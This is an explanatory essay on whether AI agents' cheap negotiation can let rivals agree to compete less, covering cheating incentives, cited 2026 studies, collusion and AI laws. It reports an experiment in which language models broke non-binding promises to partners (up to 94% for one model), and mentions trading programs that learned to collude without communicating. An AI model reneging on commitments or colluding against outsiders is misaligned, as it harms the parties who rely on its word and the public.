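Rivals could save money by agreeing to compete less. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining is cheap enough. A factory, for example, might pay its neighbours to put up with some smoke, or they might pay it to install a filter. But finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them often costs more than the deal is worth.

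Obadia (2026), in a research plan for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says that AI is making these costs collapse. Shahidi and colleagues explain that AI agents can conduct many negotiations at once, continue them for months and check whether the other side is keeping its word, all at little cost. They don't claim that rivals will use this ability to limit their own efforts, and they think the overall effect on welfare is uncertain. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* and argues that AI agents could let people escape "zero-sum traps" that have troubled societies for centuries.

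Two rivals for $100 million could save $20 million each by agreeing to spend $5 million instead of $25 million. Each would still win half the time, and would expect to keep $45 million instead of $25 million. But a firm that secretly breaks the agreement does best by spending about $17 million. It then wins 78% of the time and expects to keep $60 million, while its honest rival expects to keep only $17 million. Low bargaining costs don't remove that temptation. To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than $15 million, or more than $31 million if the firms detect only half of all cheating.

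*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the same point about a different harm. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but those workers' lost spending hurts every firm. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only a tenth of the lost sales. Automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so a voluntary promise to hold back won't last, however easy it is to negotiate.

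An experiment with AI agents shows how much enforcement can matter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models played a board game. Most moves required a player to pay a red or blue chip, but each player started with only one colour, so it often needed its partner's help. When promises to pay for a partner's moves were not binding, the models broke 32% of them on average. Haiku-4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

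The models could then negotiate a contract before play began. A program carried out its terms automatically, and a player who couldn't hand over what it had promised scored zero. With these contracts, the two players' combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. Contracts in ordinary language did much worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with such contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with automatic contracts. The models seem to have relied too heavily on the written agreement and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

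Enforcement is easy in the game because every move is visible to the program. In most contests, rivals can hide effort. Two law firms can count the document requests they exchange, but neither can see how much computing time the other uses to look for weaknesses in its case. A limit on requests could therefore lead both firms to do more of this hidden work. Krier suggests holding money in escrow and keeping records of each party's reputation, but somebody would still have to detect the breach.

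Agents can also fail to agree even when a deal would suit both sides. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of one agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and another that walks away after two. A person would probably notice the problem, but agents that follow fixed instructions may repeat the failure thousands of times. More flexible agents should make fewer such mistakes.

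### Outsiders and collusion

A truce is harder to arrange with more rivals. When ten equal contestants compete for the $100 million, each spends $9 million and expects to keep $1 million. If all ten agree to spend only $1 million, each expects to keep $9 million. But if one refuses to sign, it can spend $21 million, win 70% of the time and expect to keep $49 million. The other nine are still better off than with no agreement, at about $2.3 million each, but each would rather be the one that refused. A newcomer who arrives after the agreement has a similar opportunity.

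Krier proposes a partial solution for a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each homeowner privately tells an agent the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into one offer. Anyone who asks for too much risks getting nothing. This method works only when the deal fails without everyone's consent, which isn't true of a truce among rivals.

The people who provide the prize may not be part of the negotiation either. When two companies in a lawsuit agree to exchange fewer documents, they save money and probably spare the court some work. But if two suppliers agree not to undercut each other for a government contract, taxpayers pay more. Competition law generally forbids agreements like the suppliers'. The simulated trading programs described earlier learned to collude without communicating, and agents that can bargain with less effort could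 make collusion easier still.

Agreements therefore look most promising in lawsuits between two well-funded parties, because nobody else can enter the case, a judge can enforce the terms, and outsiders usually benefit if the parties produce less paperwork. Even there, the judge should check that the limits don't hide evidence that matters to other people, such as proof that a product is dangerous.

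### Do AI laws address this harm?

No prominent AI law or proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly address AI users who waste resources by competing for a fixed prize. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It would not affect two companies whose AIs follow instructions to overwhelm each other with legal documents. Another California law from 2025, AB 325, restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms to fix prices. It addresses firms that compete too little, while the speed race comes from a wasteful kind of competition.

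The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose comes closer, because it would charge each firm for the harm its use of AI does to the others. In the example of ten firms, the tax would equal the nine tenths of lost sales that fall on rivals. But they designed it to address lost consumer spending. A tax on all AI use in contests would have the same fault as a tax on all trades, because it would charge the housekeeper who uses AI to recover her wages as well as the company that uses it to try to exhaust its opponent.
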